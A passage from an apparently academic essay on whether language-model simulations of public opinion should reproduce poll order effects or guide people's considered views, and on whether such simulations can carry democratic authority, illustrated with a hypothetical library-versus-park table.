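Zaller and Feldman's account also has a rough parallel in models. Chawla and colleagues found that several coherent rankings together predicted models' choices better than a single one, much as a person may have several conflicting considerations. Changing the order could then change the answer by changing which ranking the model uses. This is speculative, since their experiments found inconsistencies even with the order held fixed.

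Even if the parallel holds, Zaller and Feldman's defence of opinion polls doesn't extend to language models. Different people in a poll happen to think of different considerations, and many of these chance effects cancel out when their answers are combined. When one model answers for everybody, the effects of chance may remain.

### Forecasting a poll or guiding a decision

Whether a simulation should show order effects depends on its purpose. A forecast of a poll should reproduce the poll's order effects. For example, a model predicting the 1984 survey on the qualities of a child should have made good manners much more popular when the card listed the qualities in the standard order than when it listed them in reverse. A guide to what people would endorse on reflection should give the same answer for both orders, because nobody who reflected would think that manners matter more when they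 are at the top of a list.

These hypothetical figures show the percentage of a city's residents who prefer a library to a park, and what three models predict:

| | Library listed first | Library listed last |
|---|---|---|
| Residents in a telephone poll | 49 | 51 |
| Residents after a month of discussion | 65 | 65 |
| Model A | 49 | 51 |
| Model B | 65 | 65 |
| Model C | 50 | 50 |

Model A forecasts the poll perfectly, including its small recency effect, but would mislead a council that wanted to know residents' considered view, meaning what they would decide after discussion. Model B gives the council the right answer and misses the poll by 14 to 16 points. Model C, whose results are what counterbalancing would produce from Model A, has no order effect but is still 15 points from the considered view. Removing the order effect is therefore necessary for a good guide to that view, but far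 from sufficient.

Model C would perfectly forecast a poll that reversed the options for half the sample, since its 50% matches the poll's order-balanced share. To forecast a fixed-order poll accurately, a model needs an order effect that matches the respondents' in size and direction. The models in Huang and Zhang's study favoured the first option, whereas Gallup's telephone respondents favoured the last, so the models' uncorrected answers would forecast a fixed-order telephone poll like Gallup's less accurately than their order-balanced answers would.

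The two aims also need different evidence. A researcher can check a forecast against the next poll, but the best check on a guide is a real deliberation, which is much more expensive. Accurate forecasts don't establish that a model is a good guide, and a guide that disagrees with the polls may still be right.

It is also unclear what counts as reflection. Zaller and Feldman expected people to give more reliable answers after talking through both sides of an issue, but their data did not confirm this. They suggest that the exercise may have made people rely too much on arguments and too little on feelings. A process that makes answers consistent also may not make them better. Some economists eliminated preference reversals with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties, but this shows only that people can learn to avoid costly inconsistencies. Schwitzgebel similarly says that philosophers'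 answers might become stable without getting closer to the moral truth.

If people construct their values as they deliberate, there may be no single answer to what they would endorse. Two groups of similar citizens could hear the same arguments in different orders, reflect carefully and reach different conclusions. A simulation that always gave one result would hide this uncertainty. A better simulation would repeat the deliberation with the arguments in several orders and report how often the groups reached each conclusion, as Leike suggested doing with different participants and voting rules. Where the conclusions differ, an average would be a compromise that none of the simulated groups had endorsed.

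### Who authorised the model?

Even a model that predicted polls and considered views perfectly would face the further objection that representing people politically means acting on their behalf, which requires their authorisation. A stranger who could predict someone's vote without error would still have no right to cast it. Accurately predicting what people would choose does not confer this right, because people have to give the authorisation themselves.

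This differs from the objection that taking part in democracy is valuable in itself. Most citizens take no part in writing laws, but a parliament can represent them because they elected it and can replace it. Nobody elected the simulated members of a mini-public, and the people they imitate cannot dismiss them.

Whether a vote carries authority is a separate question from whether order affected its result. A candidate who wins narrowly because of being first on the ballot still holds office with the voters' authority. A simulated vote lacks that authority even when its options are perfectly balanced to remove any order effect.

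Defenders can reply that a simulation only needs to advise. Politicians already use polls and focus groups that have no authority to make decisions, and Leike's proposal keeps people involved in every important decision. Accuracy matters for advice, and so does whether the people who receive it know its limits, including how much it depends on the order of the options.

The reply is convincing when an accountable person considers the advice and could reject it. It is weaker for the millions of smaller value questions that Leike wants simulations to settle. If a simulated verdict goes into a model's training without anyone reviewing it, the verdict is in effect the decision, even if it is called advice.

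The public, or a legislature acting for it, could instead authorise the procedure in advance, much as a legislature lets an agency settle details under rules that the legislature can later change. The rules would have to specify which questions the simulation may settle, how people can appeal, and who sets the order of the options, since that order can decide close questions.
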